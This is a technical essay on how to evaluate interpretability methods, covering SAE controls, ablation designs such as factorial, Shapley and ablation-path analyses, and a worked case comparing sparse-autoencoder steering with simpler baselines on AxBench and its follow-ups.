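Korznikov and colleagues gave all the SAEs the same learning rate, data order and other training settings to make the comparison fair. If those settings came from experience with ordinary SAEs, they probably favour the fully trained version, and tuning the frozen versions would narrow the gaps. The controls had one small advantage, since the main comparisons used the better of two random starts for each control.

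Tuning could also widen the gaps, because the fully trained SAEs may not have been trained with the best settings. After 10 percent of training, most of their decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs can reconstruct activations without finding new directions. A learning rate that is too low would also keep the similarity high, and the experiments don't include a learning-rate search that could distinguish between these explanations.

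Tests on synthetic data show how much an SAE's design and settings can matter. When 3,200 known features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3, while the closely related TopK recovered 99.9 percent. On the more realistic SynthSAEBench data, increasing the number of active features allowed in TopK from 20 to 100 raised the average similarity between true and learned directions from 0.644 to 0.825. A poor result for one SAE at one setting is therefore weak evidence about what SAEs can learn.

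Many labs could run a direct test. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Trying five learning rates for each of the four versions, then retraining each version at its chosen rate with three new seeds, would take 32 runs, or about 16 days on one GPU. Explained variance could be used to choose the learning rates, although better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features.

Until someone runs that test, the frozen controls support only the claim that a good score for sparse probing or automated interpretability doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design, using several seeds, and examining the gap on each metric separately.

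### Randomising the model instead of the explanation

Another control trains the SAE as usual but removes what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The interpretability scores were similar in many settings. The difference in scores was larger for small models, which fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

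Heap and colleagues used random models that matched the trained ones to different degrees. Some had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. Others had the weights that Pythia had before training, which can differ greatly in scale from the trained ones. The models with matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained model, especially for the size of the feature activities. A random model of the wrong scale, like a placebo prior of the wrong strength, can create a difference that learning did not cause.

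They also fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's representation. The interpretability scores fell almost to chance, so the evaluation can detect a lack of structure. The random models must therefore have kept some structure from the text. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, which is enough for an SAE to find features that respond to particular words. A feature description such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate without revealing anything the model learned.

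To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. The measure isn't sufficient alone, because the meaningless features from the noise test also had a wide spread. A high interpretability score is better evidence that the model learned something when the SAE feature is also active on many different tokens.

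## Ablating methods with several new components

A placebo can show whether a prior's content matters, but many papers add a prior together with other changes and report a single score for the whole method. They usually include a table of ablations to show how much each change contributes to the gain. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning such experiments, lists three kinds of ablation: removing, replacing or adding a component. A placebo is a replacement. Removing a component can give a very different result from adding the same component.

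Suppose a new method adds a prior and a new feature-selection step to LIME. A researcher scores all four combinations, with higher scores being better.

| | Old feature selection | New feature selection |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Prior | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The full method scores 0.12 above the old one. How much of this comes from the prior depends on which scores the researcher compares.

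### Removing, adding and averaging

Removing the prior from the full method lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.66, a contribution of 0.06. Removing the new feature selection lowers it to 0.61, a contribution of 0.11. The two contributions sum to 0.17, which is more than the whole gain.

*Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021) describes this leave-one-component-out design as probably the most common kind of ablation. *AblateCell* (2026), a system of AI agents that reproduces and ablates computer models of biological cells, also uses it. It defines a component's effect as the full method's score minus the score without that component, and treats the component as critical if the effect is at least 5 percent of the full score. In the example, the cutoff would be 0.036, so the prior would count as critical.

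Adding the prior to the old method raises the score by only 0.01, and adding the new feature selection raises it by 0.06. These contributions sum to 0.07, less than the whole gain.

In a cumulative ablation, the researcher starts from the old method and adds the components one at a time. Each component's contribution depends on the order, although the table looks like a complete account of the gain because the steps always sum to 0.12. If the prior comes first, it contributes 0.01 and the feature selection 0.11. If the feature selection comes first, each contributes 0.06. The first step is always the effect of adding a component to the old method, and the last is always the effect of removing one from the full method. Any steps in between are effects of adding a component to a partly assembled method.

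A full factorial design runs every combination, which takes 2ᵏ versions for k components. It is the only one of these designs that measures the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both components are present:

0.72 − 0.66 − 0.61 + 0.60 = 0.05

It also lets the researcher average each component's contribution over all orders of adding them. The prior's average is (0.01 + 0.06)/2 = 0.035, and the feature selection's is (0.06 + 0.11)/2 = 0.085. These are Shapley values, as in SHAP but with components in place of input features. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to hyperparameters. It compares a default configuration with a tuned one by considering every subset of the changed settings, which captures their interactions.

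| Design | Versions for k components | Prior's result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | k + 1 | 0.06 | What would the full method lose without the prior? |
| Addition | k + 1 | 0.01 | What would the old method gain from the prior alone? |
| Cumulative addition | k + 1 | 0.01 or 0.06 | What did the prior add at its place in this order? |
| Full factorial, interaction | 2ᵏ | 0.05 | How much of the gain needs both components? |
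| Full factorial, average | 2ᵏ | 0.035 | What is a fair share of the credit for the prior? |

All the results are correct, but they support different claims. A paper that recommends adding the prior to existing versions of LIME should report 0.01. Someone deciding whether to drop the prior from the full method needs 0.06. The average, 0.035, is useful for dividing credit, but it isn't the change a user will see from switching the prior on or off.

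The prior and the feature selection each improve the score more here when the other is present. Perhaps the old selection step discards the features that the prior would have emphasised. Components can also overlap. If two components each raise the score from 0.60 to 0.70 alone but only reach 0.71 together, removing either one lowers the score by just 0.01. A table of single removals would make both look nearly useless, although removing both would lower the score by 0.11.

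Interactions are also harder to measure than differences between two scores. If each of the four scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error is 0.014 for a removal effect and 0.02 for the interaction, so the minimum reliable difference is about 1.4 times as large for the interaction. The average over orders has a standard error of 0.01, because it uses all four scores and halves the result. In the example, the interaction is 2.5 standard errors from zero, while the gain from adding the prior alone is less than one standard error. A paired test also works for the interaction if the researcher calculates the interaction separately for each input.

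### Retuning after removing a component

Suppose the researcher tuned LIME's penalty for the full method and used the same value in the version without the prior. The penalty may have been weak because the prior already kept the coefficients stable. Without the prior, a weak penalty leaves them noisy. If retuning the penalty raises the score without the prior from 0.66 to 0.70, the prior's contribution, measured by removing it, falls from 0.06 to 0.02. If retuning leaves the other three scores unchanged, the interaction also falls, from 0.05 to 0.01, and the average contributions become 0.015 for the prior and 0.105 for the feature selection.

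Retuning can only reduce a removal effect on the tuning data, provided the full method already has its best settings. Let θ* be those settings and s the selection score. If the search for the ablated version includes θ*, then

s(full, θ*) − max over θ of s(ablated, θ) ≤ s(full, θ*) − s(ablated, θ*)

If the researcher tunes the old method and then adds a component without changing the settings, the measured gain can only be too small, because the extended method might do better with other settings. Adding a component at fixed settings therefore tends to understate its value, whereas removing one tends to overstate it. These mismatched settings may account for part of an apparent interaction between components. A similar mismatch explains why a larger projection dimension made TRAK look worse until Wang and colleagues also raised its damping constant.

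Researchers should retune the ablated versions when they claim that a component makes a better method possible, since anyone building a method without that component would choose settings that work well without it. It matters most to retune settings that could partly replace the missing component, such as a penalty when the component is a prior. The full method needs the same number of tuning trials, or the ablated versions would have an advantage.

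The choices that define the test should be the same for every version of the method. It also makes sense to keep the method's own settings fixed when studying one finished method, for instance to find out whether a released explanation tool depends on its prior at the settings people will use.

An ablation with fixed settings estimates the component's effect at those settings, including any harm from settings that suit the reduced method poorly. If the reduced method is retuned, the ablation estimates the difference between the best versions the search could find with and without the component. Reporting both results is more informative than reporting only one. In the example, retuning reduces the prior's estimated effect from 0.06 to 0.02, which shows that a better penalty could replace two thirds of what the prior contributed.

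Many papers report only ablations that hold the other components fixed. *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), for example, varies one component at a time and holds the others at the values of its proposed method. This is a reasonable way to check each choice given the rest, but it can't show that the proposed combination is the best one, because it never changes two choices together. It also favours the proposed method if its developers chose those values to work together.

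Retuning all four versions with 50 trials each takes 200 trials. Sixteen versions would take 800, which is more than most compute budgets allow. A smaller search is a reasonable compromise. It retunes only one or two settings that could compensate for a removed component, with perhaps ten trials per version, and extends the range if the best value lies at its edge.

### Fractional factorial designs

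Each new component doubles the number of possible versions, so a method with seven new components has 128. A fractional factorial design tests a balanced subset of these versions, in which each component is on in half of them and each pair of components appears equally often in all four on/off combinations.

Suppose the example also includes a new sampling rule that has no effect. Instead of all eight versions, the researcher runs four: each component alone, and all three together. The scores are 0.61 for the prior, 0.66 for the feature selection, 0.60 for the sampling rule and 0.72 for the full method. A component's effect is the average score of the two versions with it minus the average of the two without it. This gives 0.035 for the prior and 0.085 for the feature selection, the same as the averages from the full factorial. But for the useless sampling rule it gives

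(0.60 + 0.72)/2 − (0.61 + 0.66)/2 = 0.025

The estimated effect of the sampling rule includes half of the interaction between the other two components, because these four versions are too few to separate them. Using a design this small therefore requires assuming that pairwise interactions are negligible. With seven components, a suitable set of 16 versions separates individual effects from pairwise interactions, but some pairwise interactions still can't be distinguished from each other, and the design still requires assuming no interactions among three or more components.

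A fractional design can estimate the effects of seven components from eight versions of the method if all interactions are negligible. Leaving out one component at a time also takes eight versions, but it estimates each effect from only two scores. The fractional design uses all eight scores for every effect, which halves the standard error.

### Ablation paths between two configurations

Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, developed a method for finding which changes mattered after an automatic search has changed many settings. It starts from one of two configurations, usually the default, and tries changing each setting that differs to its value in the other. It keeps the change that gives the best performance, then repeats this with the remaining settings until it reaches the other configuration. With p differing settings,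 this takes at most p(p + 1)/2 evaluations, instead of the 2ᵖ needed to test every combination. For 25 settings, that is 325 instead of more than 33 million.

In the LIME example, the path from the old method to the new one adds feature selection first, because 0.66 is higher than 0.61, and then the prior. This path attributes 0.06 to each component. Starting from the full method and first removing the component whose removal lowers the score least gives the same path in reverse. Neither path shows that the prior alone adds only 0.01, although the search tested the version with only the prior in its first round.

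Fawcett and Hoos used software that solves logic, optimisation and planning problems. They measured its average running time, counting a failed run as ten times the time limit. An automatic tuner had changed 21 of the 26 settings in a logic solver called SPEAR, which cut this average from 570 seconds to 1.32 seconds on test problems. Changing a single setting cut it to 1.80 seconds, which is 99.92 percent of the improvement. In each of their five scenarios, between one and four settings accounted for more than 95 percent of the gain.

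These percentages depend heavily on how bad the default was. The remaining 0.08 percent of SPEAR's improvement still cut the running time by 27 percent, from 1.80 to 1.32 seconds. If a researcher ablates a new explanation method against a badly tuned baseline, whichever change repairs the bad setting may appear to account for almost all of the improvement.

In their results for a planning program, LPG, the effect of one change depended heavily on the order in which changes were made. Changing a setting called ri_list to its tuned value raised the average time from 22 to 372 seconds when every other setting was at its default. On the ablation path, the same change came after seven others and raised the average only from 1.067 to 1.069 seconds. A table of single additions would have made ri_list look very harmful, although it does almost no harm in the tuned program.

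The path describes only the differences between its two ends. Because each step is chosen greedily, a different order might reach good performance in fewer changes. Fawcett and Hoos ran the procedure in both directions to reduce this risk. They also scored the path on separate test problems, which matters because keeping the best change in every round favours lucky scores. To save computation, they dropped clearly worse candidates early in each round. For one optimisation program, this and a limit on the number of problems cut processor time from about 32 days to under 5.

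### Functional analysis of variance

An ablation path shows what separates two configurations, but a researcher may want to know which settings matter across the whole search space. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, answered this by splitting the performance f of a configuration θ into separate terms:

f(θ) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(θⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(θⱼ, θₖ) + …

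Here f₀ is the average performance over the whole space. The main effect fⱼ is the performance at a given value of setting j, averaged over all values of the other settings, minus f₀. The term fⱼₖ is the average performance at given values of settings j and k, minus f₀ and the main effects of both settings. The importance of each term is its share of the total variance.

In the LIME example, with all four versions weighted equally, the prior accounts for 13.5 percent of the variance, the feature selection for 79.6 percent and their interaction for 6.9 percent. The prior's average share of the 0.12 gain was 29 percent. Its share of the variance is smaller because variance squares each effect, which gives larger effects more weight. A share of variance also doesn't show whether a component helped or hurt.

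Since nobody can run every configuration, Hutter and colleagues fit a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to the configurations already tried. They then calculate the averages exactly from the forest's predictions. In one test, they knew a topic model's performance at all 288 points on a grid and fitted the forest to 100 of them. The predicted effects closely matched the true ones. Batch size alone accounted for 65 percent of the variance, and its interaction with a second setting accounted for 18 percent.

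This approach is attractive for explanation methods because it can use the log of an ordinary tuning search. It assumes the forest predicts well across the search space, which is doubtful where the search tried few configurations. It also weights all values in the space equally, so adding a range of very poor values for one setting makes that setting look more important.

Hutter and colleagues addressed the second problem by treating all configurations worse than a chosen level as equally bad. For one optimisation program, main effects accounted for 55 percent of the variance over the whole space, but only 5 percent when the researchers counted just the improvements over the default. Most of the settings that seemed important over the whole space were ones that users should leave at their defaults.

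For SPEAR on the same type of problem, all the main effects together accounted for 76 percent of the variance, while one setting accounted for 99.92 percent of the gain along the ablation path. Fawcett and Hoos suggested that this setting matters more among good configurations. That is plausible, but the two percentages also measure different things. The first is a share of the variance over the whole search space, and the second is a share of the improvement between two configurations.

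### Concept-TRAK's cumulative ablation

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, adapted training-data attribution to image generators. Their method looks for the training images from which a model learned one concept in a picture, such as a character, separately from the picture's style. They tested it by training a model on new concepts from a few example images, mixing those examples with 100,000 others, and measuring how often the method ranked them in its top ten. Their ablation used 48 samples.

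| Version | Recall | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.040 | |
| + loss that targets the concept | 0.261 | 0.221 |
| + new loss for the training images | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| + deterministic noise | 0.564 | 0.229 |
| + gradient normalisation | 0.955 | 0.391 |

The combination clearly beats TRAK on this test, and each addition raised the average in this order. These results don't establish that normalisation is the most important component, because its 0.391 is the effect of removing it, while the 0.221 for the first loss is the effect of adding it. The table also covers only one of the 24 possible orders for adding the four components, and five of the sixteen possible versions.

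The most useful missing version is TRAK with normalisation alone. These image generators work through many noise levels, and the levels with the largest gradients can dominate the result unless normalisation divides the gradient at each level by its length. Park and colleagues mention earlier work that had already corrected for this imbalance, so a reader would want to know how much the correction alone improves the old methods. A large improvement in TRAK would mean that much of the gain comes from this simple correction, while a small one would mean that the new losses are essential to the final score.

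Park and colleagues also don't report whether they retuned the damping constant for each row of the ablation. For the main comparison, they tried values over eight orders of magnitude for each competing method and reported the best result. If they used one value or rule throughout the ablation, the intermediate versions may have scored lower than they could have, which would overstate the gains from the later components.

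With 48 samples, the smallest gain, 0.074, is also uncertain. Its standard error would be about 0.09 if recall were all or nothing for each sample and the rows were independent. Pairing the samples could reduce this error, but the benchmark has only 20 concepts, so some samples share a concept and provide less independent evidence. The gain of 0.391 is more than four times this standard error and is very unlikely to be noise.

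In another experiment, Park and colleagues averaged every method's gradients over 256 generated images of a concept, which an ablation of the losses alone would not test. Precision was 0.91 for Concept-TRAK, 0.895 for DAS and 0.89 for D-TRAK, the last two being older attribution methods. Averaging made the older methods nearly as good on this benchmark at tracing a concept across many images, so Concept-TRAK's advantage is mostly in tracing a concept within a single image.

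### Was the Gated SAE only correcting shrinkage?

An ablation can also test a specific rival explanation for a method's improvement. A standard SAE with a penalty on the sum of its feature activities makes those activities too small. If one feature should have an activity of 1 and the penalty strength is 1, the SAE chooses the activity z that minimises (1 − z)² + z, which is 0.5. In 2024, the Gated SAE addressed this by splitting the encoder into a gate, which determines which features are active, and a second part, which estimates how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate.

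Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) reported in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that gated sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Because training a gated SAE takes up to 50 percent more computation, they gave the standard SAEs 50 percent more features. But the gain might have come entirely from correcting the shrunken feature activations of standard SAEs, and a much simpler fix could do that.

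Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a standard SAE, froze the directions in its encoder and decoder, and then learned a new scale and shift for each feature. The resulting SAE had the same architecture as a Gated SAE of the same size and no longer shrank its activations. On a one-layer language model, its reconstruction improved a little at each level of sparsity, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They concluded that Gated SAE training also finds better directions.

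This is stronger evidence than removing one part of the Gated SAE would have given, because it tests the simple explanation directly by adding the correction to the old method. The result shows that the correction alone isn't enough, but the correction could still matter a lot within the Gated SAE. Testing that would require a version with the new directions and the old shrinkage. In the LIME example, the prior also added almost nothing alone but contributed 0.06 to the full method.

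The standard SAE tends to keep many features weakly active, which raises its count of active features without helping the reconstruction much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping these weak activations after training might close some of the gap. A control with both a tuned threshold and the new scale and shift would test the two simple fixes together.

The Gated SAE paper also tests three changes to the method, one at a time, and compares whole curves of reconstruction against sparsity. Letting an auxiliary training loss update the decoder made the results worse. Removing a scaling parameter caused a slight drop, and so did giving the two parts of the encoder separate weights, even though this made the model more flexible. The paper concludes that every key part is necessary for strong performance, but this overstates the importance of the scaling parameter, which it elsewhere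 calls helpful but not critical.

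## A worked case: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Since January 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are any good for steering language models. Steering means changing a model's internal activations while it writes, so that the text expresses a chosen concept. At some layer the model represents each token as a list of numbers h, and the researcher replaces it with

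h + αw

where w is a direction that stands for the concept and α is the strength. With an SAE, w is usually the decoder direction of a single feature. If α is too small, the text doesn't change. If it is too large, the model repeats itself or ignores the question.

Published average scores for SAE steering range from below 0.1 to around 0.6 on versions of the same benchmark. The papers differ in how features, steering strengths and test concepts were chosen, and one also used a different formula for the score.

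### The original comparison

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of steering two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the features of public SAEs, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment".

For each concept, they built a training set of 144 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that worked the concept into the answer to some instruction, and the model under study supplied 72 ordinary responses. To test steering, they gave the model everyday instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

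3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. In one example, the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The SAE-steered model produced text that called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the turnout. Its ratings of 1, 1 and 2 gave a score of 1.2. A prompted model produced a proper explanation with some enthusiasm, and its ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gave 1.5.

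The table shows results for eight of the methods, averaged over the four layers. Detection measures how well a method recognises text containing the concept. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds an instruction written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
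| LoRA | trains a small change to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | uses the feature that best detects the concept in the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
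| Probe | uses the direction of a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task. ReFT-r1, which did much better, is their own method.

### How the methods were tuned

The strength search was even-handed. Wu and colleagues tried the same 14 strengths for every method that adds a direction, expressing each strength as a multiple of the direction's largest observed activation. For each concept, they chose the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others, so that picking the best of 14 did not inflate the reported score.

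Prompting and LoRA have no such strength to tune in this setup, so they got no search per concept. Prompting still won by a wide margin. Tuning it more could not reverse the result, and the same holds for any method that wins on a smaller budget.

The training settings are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues tuned them on ten concepts, separately for each method. The values they list form 192 combinations for ReFT-r1 on the smaller model and 40 for LoRA. DiffMean needs no training, and the SAEs were already trained. To save computation, Wu and colleagues chose the settings of the direction-based methods by detection score rather than steering score. Detection was a poor basis for choosing steering settings, since the probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Settings chosen by steering score might therefore improve the steering results of the probe and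 ReFT-r1.

The paper did test other ways of steering with the SAEs. Clamping a feature, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, scored 0.088, and two further variants scored 0.090 and 0.152. The table reports the best of the four, which was 0.165 for adding the direction. But the paper used only one SAE per layer, the one for which Neuronpedia had labels. For Gemma-2-2B, that SAE was trained on the base model, while the experiments steered the instruction-tuned version.

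### What the supervised methods knew

The methods also had different information. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean all learned from responses that another language model had written to include the concept, which is the behaviour the test rewards. The SAE learned from unlabelled text and had only a feature with a matching label for each concept.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels gives every concept a feature, but labelling errors put the SAEs at a disadvantage. A language model wrote the labels by looking at text that activates each feature, and some are probably wrong. Suppose a feature labelled "rental services" really responds to any mention of a contract. The supervised methods still learn the tested concept from 72 examples about rental services, while the SAE is scored on a feature that detects contracts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results partly reflect the limits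 of automatic labelling.

SAE-A was meant to give the SAE the same information as the other methods, so it uses the 144 labelled examples to pick a feature. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost as high as DiffMean's, but steering fell slightly. The labelled examples were enough to find features that recognise a concept, but those features were no better at producing it.

The cleanest comparison in the study is between SAE-A and DiffMean. Both add a single direction and use the same strengths and examples, so DiffMean's lead of 0.082 can't come from extra labels or a larger strength search, though it could still come from the rule for picking the SAE feature.

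### Picking features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this rule was the problem. They distinguished features that respond to something in the input from features that change what the model writes next.

Both of their scores start from a list of 20 tokens. Multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores shows which tokens the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researcher gives the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplifies the feature tenfold, and looks at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

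P = (1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is P with the amplified feature minus P without it. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled data.

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. One feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature, whose list consisted of forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

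SAE-A could improve detection without improving steering because choosing the feature that best detects a concept favours features that respond to input.

### The two- to threefold improvement

Arad and colleagues then reran the benchmark on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE results. The table lists their scores beside the figures they took from the original study.

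| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the improvement came from rerunning the experiment with no filter, which accounts for 0.247 of the 0.330 increase in score at layer 31 and 0.102 of the 0.355 increase at layer 20. Filtering then raised the rerun's score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

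Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. They had also switched the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and changed how they chose the strength.

Another change, to the order of averaging, can only push scores up. The original procedure takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the five test responses first, and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose all five responses get 2 for instruction and fluency, but only one includes the concept, with a rating of 2. The original procedure gives scores of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The new one averages the concept ratings to 0.4 and then gives

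3 / (1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.86

The same ratings produce more than twice the score. The new order can never give a lower result, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. Nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the jump this explains, but anyone with the individual ratings could recompute the scores in a few minutes. Until then, comparing these SAE scores with LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores from the original study is unsafe. (One comparison is also slightly off in the paper's favour. It puts the filtered SAE at 90.7 percent of the best comparable method at layer 20, which matches LoRA's 0.602. Against ReFT-r1, the best of the methods in that category, it is 86.7 percent.)

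### Did the first result measure SAEs or the choice of features?

Another problem with the filter is that it removes concepts from the test, while the LoRA figures still cover all 500. When a feature has a low output score, Arad and colleagues drop its concept too, rather than looking for a better feature for it. In their broader sample of features from all layers, a cutoff of only 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the features.

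Suppose half the concepts are easy and half are hard. LoRA scores 0.8 on the easy ones and 0.4 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.6. The SAE scores 0.55 and 0.05, for an average of 0.3. If the filter keeps only the easy concepts, the SAE's reported score rises to 0.55, which looks close to LoRA's average of 0.6 across all concepts. On the easy concepts alone, LoRA is still ahead by 0.25.

The filtered result shows that the original average mixed features that can steer with many that hardly affect the output, so the first study partly measured how people picked features. But it also measured what people would get in practice, since anyone who looked up a concept on Neuronpedia in early 2025 would have got one of those features, whether or not it worked. To show that SAEs can do better, someone has to start from the concept and find a working feature for it. A filter that drops the difficult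 concepts doesn't do this.

### Comparing selection rules on equal subsets

If stricter selection raises the average by itself, two selection rules are comparable only when they keep the same number of features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and tested 100 features from each SAE at six strengths.

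Their selection rule ignores the list of 20 tokens. It amplifies a feature and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes:

ΔC = log(p before / p after)

where p is the probability of the most likely token. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. Features with a large change in either direction are candidates. The rule doesn't check whether the change has anything to do with the concept, so a feature that makes the model say "the" with great confidence would also qualify.

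| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues kept the original order of averaging, and their unfiltered scores are close to those in the original study. Selecting by output score raised the scores by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. This is better evidence for the output score than the two- to threefold figure, because everything else stayed the same. The comparison also extends the result to a second family of models.

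The evidence for the new rule is weaker. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of features, such as the top one to five in each direction or the most extreme 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent. That makes 18 sets if the directions count separately. They tested the sets for steering and kept the best one.

Suppose the steering scores of single features have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of five random features then has a standard deviation of 0.09, and the best of five such sets would beat the mean by 0.10 on average, which is close to the new rule's 0.095 lead over the output score on Gemma-2-2B. The real sets overlap, so the bias is probably smaller than 0.10, but averaging over 30 SAEs doesn't remove it. If the output-score rule got only one set of the matching size, the new rule had more tries, even though both used the same number of features.

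The headline improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score also doesn't follow from the averages in the table, which imply 41, 37 and 13 percent. Perhaps Wang and colleagues averaged the percentage improvements of individual SAEs, which would give a lot of weight to those whose scores started near zero.

Before any selection, they found a rank correlation of 0.30 between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well those features steered. With that correlation, the more interpretable of two SAEs is also the better one for steering about 65 percent of the time. Choosing an SAE or a feature because its label is accurate is therefore a weak way to tune for steering.

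Each rule keeps its own set of features, so the test concepts differ between rules even when the subsets are the same size. The table also has no results for LoRA or prompting. It can help decide how to pick SAE features, but it can't show whether SAEs match simpler methods.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a more direct reply that they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic feature labels with ones based on human judgements.

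Their labels are the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A post about a baseball game might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". For each SAE feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted that a tag applied whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They tried 19 thresholds for each feature-tag pair and scored the predictions with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs on each forum.

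To steer the model, the researchers clamped the feature at one of 20 values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. For each pair, they generated 400 responses, one to each of 20 instructions at each value. They chose the value using 15 instructions and scored it on the other five, then rotated the split and repeated the procedure ten times.

They say that, unlike the original study, they chose the strength separately for each feature instead of using one strength for all. This appears to be a mistake, since Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength independently for every concept. The new search is the same kind of search but more thorough, with 20 values instead of 14 and 15 instructions instead of five.

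Their labelling method has several settings of its own, including the minimum number of posts and a constant in the F1 score that controls how heavily false positives count. They tuned these by hand, using the concept ratings for layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and seven forums. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning. SAE steering generally improved at both layers, so the settings do not seem to have overfitted to layer 32.

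On several forums, the SAE features scored around 0.6, about the same as LoRA in the original study. Prompting was still better. How well the method works may also depend on the model or its SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

### What produced the new result

In the same paper, Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a control using 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with the low ones in the original study. The control used less sparse SAEs, but the paper's ablations suggest that sparsity made little difference. The scoring and the longer strength search are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, which leaves the features and the labels as possible explanations.

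Both seem to matter. The features the method selected still steered better than random ones when they were given back their old Neuronpedia labels. The output score added only a modest amount, perhaps because matching features to the main topic of a whole post already finds many of the features that affect the output.

The new labels also made the task easier. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched from Neuronpedia labels to tags, and they suggest that the model understands simpler labels better. It is easier to write about baseball than about references to rental services and associated equipment. LoRA would probably improve for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its scores from the original study, which used the harder labels and different layers. A tie under these conditions is weak evidence that the SAE and LoRA are equally good.

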